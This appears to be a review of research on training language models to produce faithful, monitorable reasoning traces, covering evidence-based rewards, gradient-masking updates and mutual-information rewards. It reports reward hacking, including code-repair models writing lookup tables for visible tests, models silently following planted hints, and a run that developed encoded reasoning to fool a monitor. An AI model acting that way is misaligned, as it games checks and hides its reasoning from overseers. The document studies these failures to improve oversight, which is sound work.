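| Average | 60.8% → 69.3% | 80.8% → 87.0% | 43.1% → 44.5% |

The paper reports improvements of about 14% for evidence to reasoning and 7.7% for reasoning to answer. These are relative gains, equal to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. The same judge supplied the training reward and the evidence-to-reasoning scores in the table, so part of that gain may reflect the judge's biases. Xu and colleagues used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess existing search models, but they don't report its scores for VERITAS.

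The evidence gain averaged 13.3 points on the two training datasets and about half that, 6.5 points, on the five new ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model wrote its answer into the final reasoning far more often than before, but its reasoning used the documents barely more.

The word-matching reward seems to have been unnecessary. A model trained with only the evidence reward averaged 69.7%, 86.9% and 44.7% on the three measures, almost the same as the model trained with both rewards.

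The timing of the evidence reward mattered more. In the main runs, the researchers rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the data, then phased in the other rewards. When they used the evidence reward from the start, the evidence score reached 76.6%, but accuracy fell to 43.3%. They regard this as reward hacking, in which the model optimizes the faithfulness score before it has explored enough ways of answering. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the early reward raised the evidence score to 59.5% without reducing accuracy, so the delay may explain why VERITAS improved so little there.

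### Checking citations and individual claims

CRAFT gives the model its documents instead of having it search. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations to them, and answers. Its reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- whether the response has the required format (if it doesn't, the whole reward is zero);
- how well the listed documents match the ones known to contain the evidence;
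- how closely the answer matches the correct one;
- the share of a judge's checks that the trace passes.

The judge, Qwen3-Max, checks whether the reasoning follows the plan and cites only the listed documents, whether the cited documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows. These checks come closer to testing entailment than the question in VERITAS's prompt does.

Liu and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, half from MuSiQue and a quarter each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and tested on 2,000 from each dataset. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the table gives the share of correct answers, then the share of traces the judge found faithful.

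| Dataset | Untrained | Trained without the judge's reward | Trained with all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 36.9% / 58.3% | 51.4% / 71.2% | 54.4% / 80.4% |
| HotpotQA | 57.0% / 83.7% | 63.6% / 91.8% | 66.6% / 95.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.7% / 76.9% | 75.9% / 89.3% | 78.7% / 94.8% |

The judge's reward improved both measures on every dataset. But training with only the rewards that a program can calculate still produced more than half of each gain in faithfulness.

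To validate the judge, two annotators applied the same four checks to 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained model, and the judge agreed with them 93% of the time. Agreement was high because most traces were sound, but the judge missed many of the bad ones. It passed 25 of the 108 traces in which the annotators found unsupported claims, and 33 of the 113 in which they found citation problems. The judge made the same kind of mistake on the paper's own example of success. It accepted the citations in the trained model's trace for the income question, which lists documents 8 and 4 but also cites document 2, a mismatch that a simple program could have caught.

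A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave scores about two points lower on average but ranked the untrained and trained versions in the same order, so the gains don't depend on one judge's scoring. Liu and colleagues left tests on other datasets to future work, so it is unknown whether the gains depend on the training datasets.

### Penalising unsupported sentences

FaithRL, the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, scores each sentence of a trace separately. A small model checks whether the supplied passage supports the sentence. The sentence gets a reward of 1 if it is supported and the final answer is correct, and −1 otherwise.

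When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from just before it. Training compares the two versions, which share a beginning, so the difference in reward applies only to the part that differs. Most of the gain depended on this step. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the passage supported an average of 66.2% of answers before training, 79.8% after FaithRL, and 67.2% after training without the new continuations.

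Rewarding supported sentences encouraged padding. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, one model repeatedly named each film's director and gave dates for both men, but never compared the dates. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for sentences that closely resembled an earlier one, by 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second and so on, down to zero. The example also shows that checking sentences one by one is not enough, since every sentence can have support while the trace as a whole supports no answer.

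FaithRL trained on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Four of its five main test datasets, SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and NQ, were not used in training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of supported answers rose by 16 points on HotpotQA and by an average of 13 points on those four, so most of the gain carried over to new datasets.

The share of unsupported sentences in NewsQA traces with correct answers also fell, from 21.0% to 7.5% for this model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. This is better evidence of transfer than VERITAS provides, because the dataset was new and the grader was a different model from the training checker, although it covers only small models. Accuracy rose on maths problems too, from 71.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 75.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K, but the researchers did not report whether the traces improved there.

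### A supporting document may not be the source

All three methods reward faithfulness to sources. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues explain how this differs from faithfulness to the model's own process. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a passage that agrees and cites it. The passage supports the answer, but the citation misreports where the answer came from. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

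Search-R1's trace about Louisa Goldman is unfaithful to the passage, but it may accurately record how the model misread the text.

Wallat and colleagues estimated that models had added as many as 57% of their citations after the fact in this way. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated their test with better controls and included Search-R1. In one case, a model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still available.

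On NQ questions, the citation moved in this way in 14.0% of cases for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 12.8% for Search-R1. Two other search agents had similar rates, so rewarding correct answers had not made citations noticeably more faithful, though the study could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points. A moved citation shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the altered passage now contains part of the answer.

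Khan and Bhuyan did not test VERITAS, CRAFT or FaithRL, and none of the three papers reports how often answers change when the supporting passage is missing. CRAFT's results on MuSiQue give a reason for doubt, because a model trained to answer without a trace was correct 56.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model that wrote a full trace. Many of those answers evidently didn't require written reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the trace raised accuracy from 67.2% to 78.7%.

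Rewarding models for supported claims may even discourage some honest reports. A model might truthfully write, "The passages don't settle this, but I remember that it was Berlin". FaithRL's checker and CRAFT's judge would probably mark that claim as unsupported, while a model that cited a passage chosen to fit its memory would score better.

### What the rewards achieve

A trace supported by its cited evidence is useful even if it misreports how the model reached its answer. For example, someone who wants to know the capital of Germany can read the cited passage to confirm the answer. The results show that training can make traces easier to check in this way without lowering average accuracy, and for FaithRL the improvement extends to passages from a new dataset.

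Removing unsupported steps can also prevent later errors. The FaithRL researchers collected traces that reached correct answers through unsupported statements, and had GPT-5.2 turn those statements into new questions about the same passages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That rate is inflated because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. Still, it suggests that the unsupported statements often reflected real misunderstandings.

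After FaithRL, the model gave supported answers to 65.5% of these questions, up from 40.5%. Some improvement was likely after any further training, since the researchers chose questions the original model got wrong. But ordinary GRPO reached only 52.9%, so FaithRL probably corrected some of the misunderstandings as well as removing the sentences that revealed them.

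## Changing the training update so that the answer depends on the trace

A model can ignore its own reasoning trace when it answers, just as it can ignore a passage it cites. It sees both the question and the trace, and a reward for the right answer reinforces its reliance on whichever it used. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) keep the same reward but change how it adjusts the model's parameters, so that training mainly strengthens the model's reliance on the trace.

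### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Write P for the prompt, C for the trace (the chain of thought) and A for the answer. Jia and colleagues want whatever matters to the answer to travel from P to C to A, with no direct route from P to A. This gives them three requirements:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low;
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0;
- necessity: changing C changes A.

H(A | C) is the conditional entropy, or how uncertain the answer remains to someone who has read the trace. It is zero if the trace settles the answer and 2 bits if four options remain equally likely. I(P; A | C) is the conditional mutual information, or how far that uncertainty falls when the reader also sees the prompt:

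I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).

Each property can hold without the other two. In these invented cases, a professor endorses one of four options, each equally often.

| What the model does | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes a sound argument for B, then gives the professor's answer | Yes, to an outside reader | No | No |
| Picks A or B at random, whatever the prompt and trace contain | No | Yes | No |
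| Writes "I will go with the professor", then finds the professor's choice in the prompt | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the trace leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the answer and the prompt removes all of it, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. The trace still matters, because changing it to "I will ignore the professor" would change the answer. The random model is only trivially complete. One bit of uncertainty about its answer remains with or without the prompt, so the prompt adds no information.

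The first row depends on who judges sufficiency. Entropy is never negative, so I(P; A | C) can't exceed H(A | C). If the trace completely determined the model's own answer, H(A | C) would be zero and completeness would follow. The properties are logically independent here, as Jia and colleagues say, only because an outside model judges sufficiency. That model can rate the argument for option B as conclusive while the model that wrote it answers with option C.

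As with the earlier measures of reliance on the trace, all three properties can hold even when the trace omits the professor's influence. If the professor's opinion leads the model to invent an argument for B and the model answers from that argument, the influence has passed through the trace, as the framework requires, but no sentence reports it. Testing whether the model discloses a cue therefore still requires a separate test.

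### Entropy, masks and gradients

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its answer. This measure has a similar purpose to the SR score of Yu and colleagues. Low entropy means that the reference model assigns high probability to one answer, which may differ from the original model's answer.

Completeness and necessity each have two measures. One pair uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it computes each new one. Setting an attention score to minus infinity gives the earlier token a weight of zero, which masks it. The researchers mask either the prompt or the trace from the answer, then compare the resulting answer probabilities with the ordinary ones:

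KL-DE = KL(*p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | C)), and KL-Nec = KL(*p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | P)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers, which is zero when the distributions *p* and *q* match. "DE" stands for the direct effect of the prompt. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.90 and C a probability of 0.10. Masking the prompt changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, while masking the trace changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12. With natural logarithms, KL-DE is 0.226 and KL-Nec is 0.002, so this model relies on the prompt and barely uses the trace.

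Masking the prompt doesn't remove all of its influence on the answer, because the model computed its internal states for the trace while attending to the prompt, and the answer can still use those states. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers blocked attention from the answer to the question, information from the question still reached the answer through the tokens in between. A professor's opinion in the prompt could reach the answer the same way without appearing in the written trace.

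The other pair of measures uses gradients. For each token *t*, the researchers calculate *g*ₜ, the size of the change in the answer's loss for a tiny change in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Then

Grad-DE = sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt / sum over all tokens,

Grad-Nec = sum of *g*ₜ over the trace / sum over all tokens.

If the prompt accounts for 30 units, the trace for 60 and the answer's own tokens for 10, Grad-DE is 0.30 and Grad-Nec is 0.60. The words of the trace stay fixed during this calculation, so Grad-DE includes prompt information that reaches the answer through the trace's internal states, which is an advantage over masking. However, both scores are sums over tokens, so a longer trace can gain a larger share even if no step in it matters more. A gradient also describes only very small changes, so replacing a whole step might have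 a different effect.

### A validation with two models

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, using GPQA questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% of the other model's. Entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec also ranked Qwen3-8B as the more faithful. KL-Nec gave the opposite ranking, and the difference was statistically significant.

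The researchers conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable by itself. Another possibility is that it measured necessity correctly, but that the traces that disclosed the hint were not necessarily the ones the answer depended on. If a hint is enough to produce the answer, masking the trace will change little, even when the trace credits the hint. As Lanham and colleagues point out, a model can settle on an answer first and then describe its reasons accurately.

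Agreement on the order of two models is weak support for the other measures, because any measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also not independent, since a larger share for the prompt usually means a smaller one for the trace. The statistical tests show that the models differ on each measure, but not that faithfulness causes the difference. The standard of comparison is also questionable, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that failing to mention a hint does not by itself prove that a trace is unfaithful.

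A separate problem with KL-DE was that, on a model trained to repair code, it rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer, so a high value did not necessarily indicate a shortcut. Grad-DE varied more smoothly, and Jia and colleagues made the gradient scores their main measures.

### Hiding the question from the answer

The most direct way to make an answer depend on the trace is to remove the question before the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. The model reads the question and writes a trace, then predicts the answer from the trace alone. Its accuracy averaged 66.6% on five datasets, compared with 70.2% for a model trained the same way except that it could still see the question when answering. Without the question, accuracy was 13 points lower on MMLU but about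 one point higher on ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two ARC question sets.

Corrupting the trace usually hurt performance more when the model couldn't see the question. On ARC, that model's accuracy fell by 25 points more than that of the model that could see the question. Viteri and colleagues say this training makes the trace sufficient for the answer, but they don't claim full faithfulness, because the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace that fits it.

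*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) masks the question instead of deleting it. It first fine-tunes the model on ordinary traces and on three kinds of altered example: a trace that argues for a wrong answer, a question with a misleading comment from a professor, and a trace with no question. In the altered examples, the loss covers only the answer. At inference, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, but they can still attend to the answer options. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the easier ARC questions. The filler score is the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace, and the overall score combines it with three other tests of reliance on the trace.

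| Version | Accuracy | Filler score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.646 |
| Training, question deleted | 93.8% | 0.374 | 0.374 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the mask. Part of that gain is automatic because a model with access to neither the question nor a meaningful trace has little information to answer from, so its answer is likely to change. The last row also suggests that a masked model uses more than the written text, since deleting the question should otherwise have given similar scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between masking and deletion to the trace's internal states, which masking preserves and deletion replaces.

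This weakens the evidence that the training transfers to other datasets. On the same ARC questions, the original model had an overall score of 0.165, the masked model scored 0.627 without any training, and the masked model trained on StrategyQA scored 0.614. These scores show that a mask works on a new dataset, but they are little evidence of whether the training carried over.

### Four changes to the GRPO update

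Jia and colleagues let the model see the whole prompt whenever it writes a response, so any improvement has to come from what the model has learned. GRPO works as usual until it has calculated the advantages. Training then runs the responses through the model again to calculate the parameter update. The four methods differ only in this calculation.

**Update mask.** While the model processes a response again, its answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the attention score from token *i* to token *j*, then

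*z*ᵢⱼ ← −∞ for every *i* in the answer and *j* in the prompt.

The model can make a rewarded answer more likely only by using the trace and its internal states. The drawback is that the model wrote the response with the prompt in view but learns from it under different conditions.

**Gradient mask.** This method avoids the mismatch by keeping the attention scores and blocking only the learning signal that passes through them. With *G*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 for attention from answer to prompt and 0 elsewhere,

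*z*ᵢⱼ ← sg(*G*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − *G*ᵢⱼ)*z*ᵢⱼ.

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged, but the algorithm treats that number as a constant when calculating the update. The answer can still depend on the prompt, but the reward doesn't directly strengthen that dependence.

**CoT Gradient.** Most of a model's parameters are weights that it applies at every token. An ordinary update adds up the contributions from all of them, while CoT Gradient keeps only those from the trace. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and a constant term b, and a mask *m* that is 1 on trace tokens and 0 elsewhere,

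Y = (X ⊙ *m*)W + (X ⊙ (1 − *m*)) sg(W) + b.

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The output Y is unchanged, but W changes only in response to trace tokens. If the prompt contributes 0.5 to one weight, the trace 0.2 and the answer 0.9, the ordinary update uses 1.6 and CoT Gradient uses 0.2. The answer still influences training because its learning signal flows back through attention to the trace. The model can therefore learn to write and represent traces that lead to rewarded answers.

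**FACT.** Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training disturbs the prompt's internal representation in the direction that most increases the loss. The disturbance is

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's representation).

When ε is 0.05, gradients of 0.3, −2.0 and 0.01 become changes of +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. Training then calculates the update with the disturbed prompt. The disturbance makes an answer that depends on fine details of the prompt less likely, so the trace becomes a more reliable source for the answer.

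None of the four methods needs a simulator, judge or monitor to score the trace. Höth and colleagues also manipulate attention, but use the result as a reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) combines separate updates for trace and output with a reward for informative traces. Jia and colleagues note that their changes could in principle work alongside such rewards. The update mask and gradient mask rule out a widely used fast implementation of attention and need memory that grows with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient and FACT avoid both problems.

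### Arithmetic with a hint that is usually right

In the first experiment, the researchers trained the small model Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each problem included a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12", and the guess was right 75% of the time. A model that always copied the professor would score 75% without doing any arithmetic, and ordinary GRPO and most of the modified versions levelled off near that score.

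With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints during training, but its traces rarely contained the hint. All four modified updates substantially raised the share of traces that contained it. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it reduced the model's reliance on the hint too.

The rate of mentions is a loose measure, though, because Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the hint's value appeared in the trace. Most hints were right, so a trace that correctly worked out the answer would usually count, even if it ignored the professor. Some of the increase may have occurred only because the models started writing their answers in their traces.

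A further test gives better evidence of what determined the answer. The researchers changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random, and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. They combined the two results as

(shift from changing the trace − shift from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts).

Shifts of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative, meaning that the model took the value mainly from the prompt. Three of the modified updates kept the score near or above zero, while FACT improved it less consistently. A trace that doesn't mention the value contains nothing to change, so the score may partly reflect differences in how often traces mention the value. Still, it shows that the values added to the traces often affected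 the answer.

### Code repair with visible tests

The second experiment gave Gemma3-4B a faulty program and a set of visible tests, and rewarded it for passing the tests. A model can earn this reward by writing a lookup table that stores the expected output for each test, instead of repairing the program. The model learned to do this under every version of training. Its pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at around 32% on the hidden tests.

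In the paper's example, the program should check whether a small grid of symbols appears inside a larger one, and the prompt tells the model not to hardcode the test inputs. After ordinary GRPO, the trace lists cases such as empty input, recommends sliding a window across the grid, and never mentions the tests, but the answer is a lookup table. After training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the answer is still a lookup table, but the trace contains the same table.

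More generally, ordinary GRPO and the gradient mask almost never produced traces that contained the table, while the other three methods often did, with CoT Gradient doing so most consistently. Using a language model as a judge gave similar results, with close to full disclosure for CoT Gradient when the trained model had cheated. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma3 showed the same pattern.

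The gradient mask's failure shows that weakening one connection may not be enough. The mask stops the reward from directly reinforcing attention to the prompt, but the answer tokens still receive prompt information, and training can adjust the other weights applied to those tokens to use it. CoT Gradient also blocks that adjustment.

These traces are less explicit about the cheating than the disclosure rates may suggest. In the example, two of the three begin with routine comments about edge cases, and the third begins by describing real bugs. All three then present the cheating code as a corrected version, and none states that the model is avoiding the real repair. A monitor could also find the table by reading the answer, so for this task the trace adds little beyond revealing the strategy before the model submits its code. The result is more useful as evidence that the update can move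 a decision into the trace. Turpin and colleagues obtained explicit admissions with VFT, but they had to fine-tune the model on edited examples, whereas no example or reward here showed the model what to disclose.

### Wrong hints after ordinary maths training

Both experiments tested the models on the shortcut they had seen in training. To test transfer, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of 17,000 maths problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only ordinary GRPO and CoT Gradient. The update mask and gradient mask were too computationally demanding at this scale, where responses could run to 10,000 tokens, and the paper gives no reason for leaving out FACT.

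The two models were about equally accurate without hints. They also followed wrong hints about equally often, whereas in the arithmetic experiment CoT Gradient had made the model more resistant to them. Among responses that followed a hint, both explicit acknowledgement of the hint and looser signs of it became less common during training with ordinary GRPO. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement stayed stable and the looser measure levelled off at around 90%. CoT Gradient also did better on the entropy and gradient measures, including on the responses that followed a hint.

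In one respect this is a harder test than the held-out cues of Hase and Potts. Their model had trained on other cues and on traces that disclosed the cues' influence, while the model trained with CoT Gradient had seen neither. The comparison is also fairer because the models compared here followed hints at equal rates, so the difference in disclosure can't come from one model resisting more hints.

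But the claim that this kind of faithfulness generalises rests on one unseen manipulation, one seven-billion-parameter model and one of the four methods. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and a wrong value placed in the prompt is among the easiest influences to name. The researchers report disclosure only for responses that followed the hint, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A model that had learned to repeat any number in the prompt would also do well on the looser measure. Explicit acknowledgement is harder to explain as mere repetition, and its stability is the best evidence for transfer.

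Explicit acknowledgement did not clearly rise above its starting level with CoT Gradient. The method mostly prevented a loss that ordinary training caused, so its benefit depends on how much the model disclosed beforehand and how much of that disclosure ordinary training would have removed. That loss probably varies between models. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on maths with ordinary rewards first made traces more monitorable and then reversed part of the gain. Models that already write long traces may therefore lose less under ordinary training, but Jia and colleagues did not test CoT Gradient on such a model.

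## Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

Jia and colleagues wanted a trace after which the prompt would tell a reader nothing more about the output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues want the trace to reveal as much as possible about the output beyond what the prompt already does. They train for this in a separate stage after the model's other training, using only the model's own probabilities and no correct answers, judge or example traces.

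With P, C and A again standing for the prompt, the trace and the output (a short answer or a whole program), the method maximises

I(C; A | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, C),

the amount of uncertainty about the output that reading the trace removes. If a model answers B and C equally often and each trace settles which one follows, this conditional mutual information is 1 bit. If the model always answers B, it is zero however good the trace is, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

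### What more information guarantees

The measure comes from earlier work by an overlapping team, which first presented it in 2025 as *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*. In the later version, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor that reads the trace to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The information in the trace then splits into two parts:

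I(C; A | P) = I(C; Y | P) + I(C; A | Y, P).

When the output is a program, the information a trace carries about it can be divided into information about whether the program cheats and information about everything else. A trace could describe the program's variables and loops in detail and read the same whether or not the program cheated. That trace would carry information about the program, but none that helps a monitor detect cheating. Mutual information between trace and output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

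The size of the first part also limits how useful the trace can be. Even an ideal monitor that reads the trace can be at most √(2 × I(C; Y | P)) more accurate than one that sees only the prompt. If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms), the limit is 20 percentage points. Real monitors do worse because they misread the trace or misjudge the output it describes.

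The property must also be one of the output, which excludes the reasons behind the output. If a trace gives factual arguments for B and doesn't mention the professor, a monitor can still use it to predict that the answer will be B, so the trace can earn a high reward. Anwar and colleagues accept this limit and describe monitorability as a weaker aim than complete faithfulness.

### A reward from two traces

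For each prompt, the model writes several traces and outputs, as it does in GRPO. The method then checks how probable each output is after its own trace and after the others:

*r*ᵢ = (1/length of output *i*) × [log P(output *i* | prompt, trace *i*) − log(average of P(output *i* | prompt, trace *k*) over all *k*)].

Suppose there are two traces and two possible one-token answers. The first trace gives B a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The rewards, with natural logarithms, are:

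| Trace and answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First trace, answer B | log(0.9/0.5) | +0.59 |
| Second trace, answer C | log(0.9/0.5) | +0.59 |
| Second trace, answer B | log(0.1/0.5) | −1.61 |

Each trace receives a reward of +0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, for an average of 0.37, which is the mutual information for this pair. If both traces gave B a probability of 0.9, the reward for answering B would be zero. The reward resembles TraceLift's uplift, but it compares a trace with other traces instead of with no trace. Correctness doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer that clearly follows from its trace receives as much as a right one.

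Because the model scores its own traces, it could also earn the reward with a code that nobody else can read. The earlier paper tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve simple equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs with the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped fooling the monitor and wrote out its steps. In three others, it fooled the monitor some of the time. In the fifth, it developed heavily encoded reasoning, which gave the highest mutual information of any run but severely reduced accuracy.

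### Weak traces first, with their meanings held in place

*Monitorability Is Trainable* makes two additions to the reward. The first directs training towards the less informative traces, broadly defined as the bottom three-quarters of each group. Every trace above the 75th percentile gets the same capped reward, so making those traces more informative does not increase the reward.

The second addition limits how far training can change what a given trace leads to. For each trace, it compares the new model's output probabilities *p* with the starting model's probabilities *q*:

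χ² = sum of (*p* − *q*)²/*q* over the possible outputs.

Suppose a trace used to lead to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. Changing these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a χ² of 0.11. Swapping the original probabilities, so that the same trace now usually leads to C, gives 7.1. Most of the experiments set the limit at 0.5 or 1, and training puts more weight on the limit whenever the model exceeds it. As in CoT Gradient, the learning signals are separate. The mutual-information reward acts only on the tokens of the trace, and the limit acts only on those of the output.

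The limit discourages a private code, because the starting model would have to read the code in the same way. It also protects the model's abilities. When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit in the compression experiment described below, accuracy on GPQA was 27.4%, compared with 46.6% with the limit. The traces were also nearly four times as long and had lower ratings.

### Restoring steps that compression removed

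Developers sometimes train models to write shorter traces, which saves compute but can remove steps that a reader needs. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b this way for 200 steps on GPQA. When all the sampled responses to a question were correct, those longer than the median lost reward. The researchers then applied their own method, again on GPQA.

A judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the coverage and legibility of each trace from 0 to 4. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a coverage of 3 and a legibility of 4 give 3.46. The table shows results with the limit set at 1. The scores after recovery are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

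| Test set | Before compression | After compression | After recovery | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

GPQA-Diamond comes from the same collection as the training questions, so MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question) and AIME (an American school maths competition) are stronger tests of transfer. Part of the gain carried over to both, but less to AIME. The percentages make the changes look larger than they are. Compression had barely lowered the MMLU-Pro score, so recovering 42% of the loss raised it by only 0.04 on a four-point scale.

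One MMLU-Pro question asks which of ten statements about neural networks is true. The compressed model wrote only that many were false and picked H. After recovery, it checked each statement before picking H, which gave readers more to check without changing the answer. On an AIME problem about the zeros of a sine function, the compressed model counted ten solutions to an equation that has only nine, and answered 150. After recovery, it excluded the endpoints, which led to the correct answer, 149.

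Accuracy rose from 44.3% in the compressed model to 46.6% in the recovered model on GPQA-Diamond, from 75.5% to 76.7% on MMLU-Pro, and from 58.8% to 64.2% on AIME. The original model had scored 77.9% on AIME.

The ratings don't depend on one judge. On the same GPQA traces, the average gain was 0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges, compared with 0.18 with GPT-5.6-Luna. This is stronger evidence than a second judge provided for CRAFT, because training here didn't use a judge.

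The cap on informative traces also helped, raising both the average score and the score of the worst of four traces in every comparison. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Here the recovered model scores 3.47 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the main score for the compressed model before recovery, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Trace length is a more serious concern, because recovery lengthened the traces and longer traces are typically easier to monitor (*Monitoring Monitorability*, 2025). Anwar and colleagues therefore trained another model with a bonus for every token in the trace. In the compression experiment, this bonus was competitive with their method. When they compared only GPQA traces of similar length, between 202 and 442 tokens, the average score still rose from 3.40 before recovery to 3.50 after it. So length doesn't explain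 the whole gain, but it explains the most in the main test of transfer to new subjects.

### Predicting unsafe answers

Length is a much weaker explanation in the safety experiments. The researchers separately trained a seven-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on each of three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. For held-out requests, they cut the traces after each sentence and had the model answer from each point. A monitor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read the request and the partial trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. A simple classifier, called a probe, made the same prediction from the model's internal activations.

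The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the monitor's score on models that the researchers rewarded only for longer traces.

| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, before → after | Monitor, before → after | Probe, before → after | Monitor, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% | 64.7% |
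| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% | 61.4% |

The monitor's predictions improved on all three benchmarks, while the traces became slightly shorter. Rewarding length made the monitor less accurate than before training. A second monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, also improved on every benchmark. None of these readers supplied a reward, so the gain is good evidence of transfer to new readers. It provides little evidence about transfer between kinds of request, because each model was tested on new questions from the benchmark it had trained on.

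The SORRY-Bench result is the easiest to interpret because the model gave unsafe answers about as often as before. On the other two benchmarks, the model's behaviour changed along with its traces. On StrongREJECT, the monitor's F1 score for unsafe answers fell from 57.7% to 53.9%. This score combines the share of unsafe answers the monitor caught with the share of its warnings that were right, and it tends to fall when unsafe answers become rarer, as they did here. Even so, a developer who mainly wants to catch unsafe answers would gain less than the table suggests.

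One request was for ways to secretly record other people's conversations. The model almost always gave a safe final answer, before and after training. Before training, its trace discussed devices and apps at length before mentioning the law, and the monitor was right on only 7 of 35 partial traces. After training, the trace mentioned consent and privacy law early, and the monitor was right on 30 of 34.

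### Copying the answer into the trace

A model could also raise mutual information by stating its answer in the trace. To test how much this would increase the reward, the researchers replaced each trace with the bare answer on 50 GPQA questions. The trained model's average reward rose only from 0.100 to 0.103 per output token. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end gave 0.105. The model therefore had little to gain from dropping its reasoning, but the bare answer still scored slightly higher than the original trace, so the reward itself does not encourage the model to show its reasoning.

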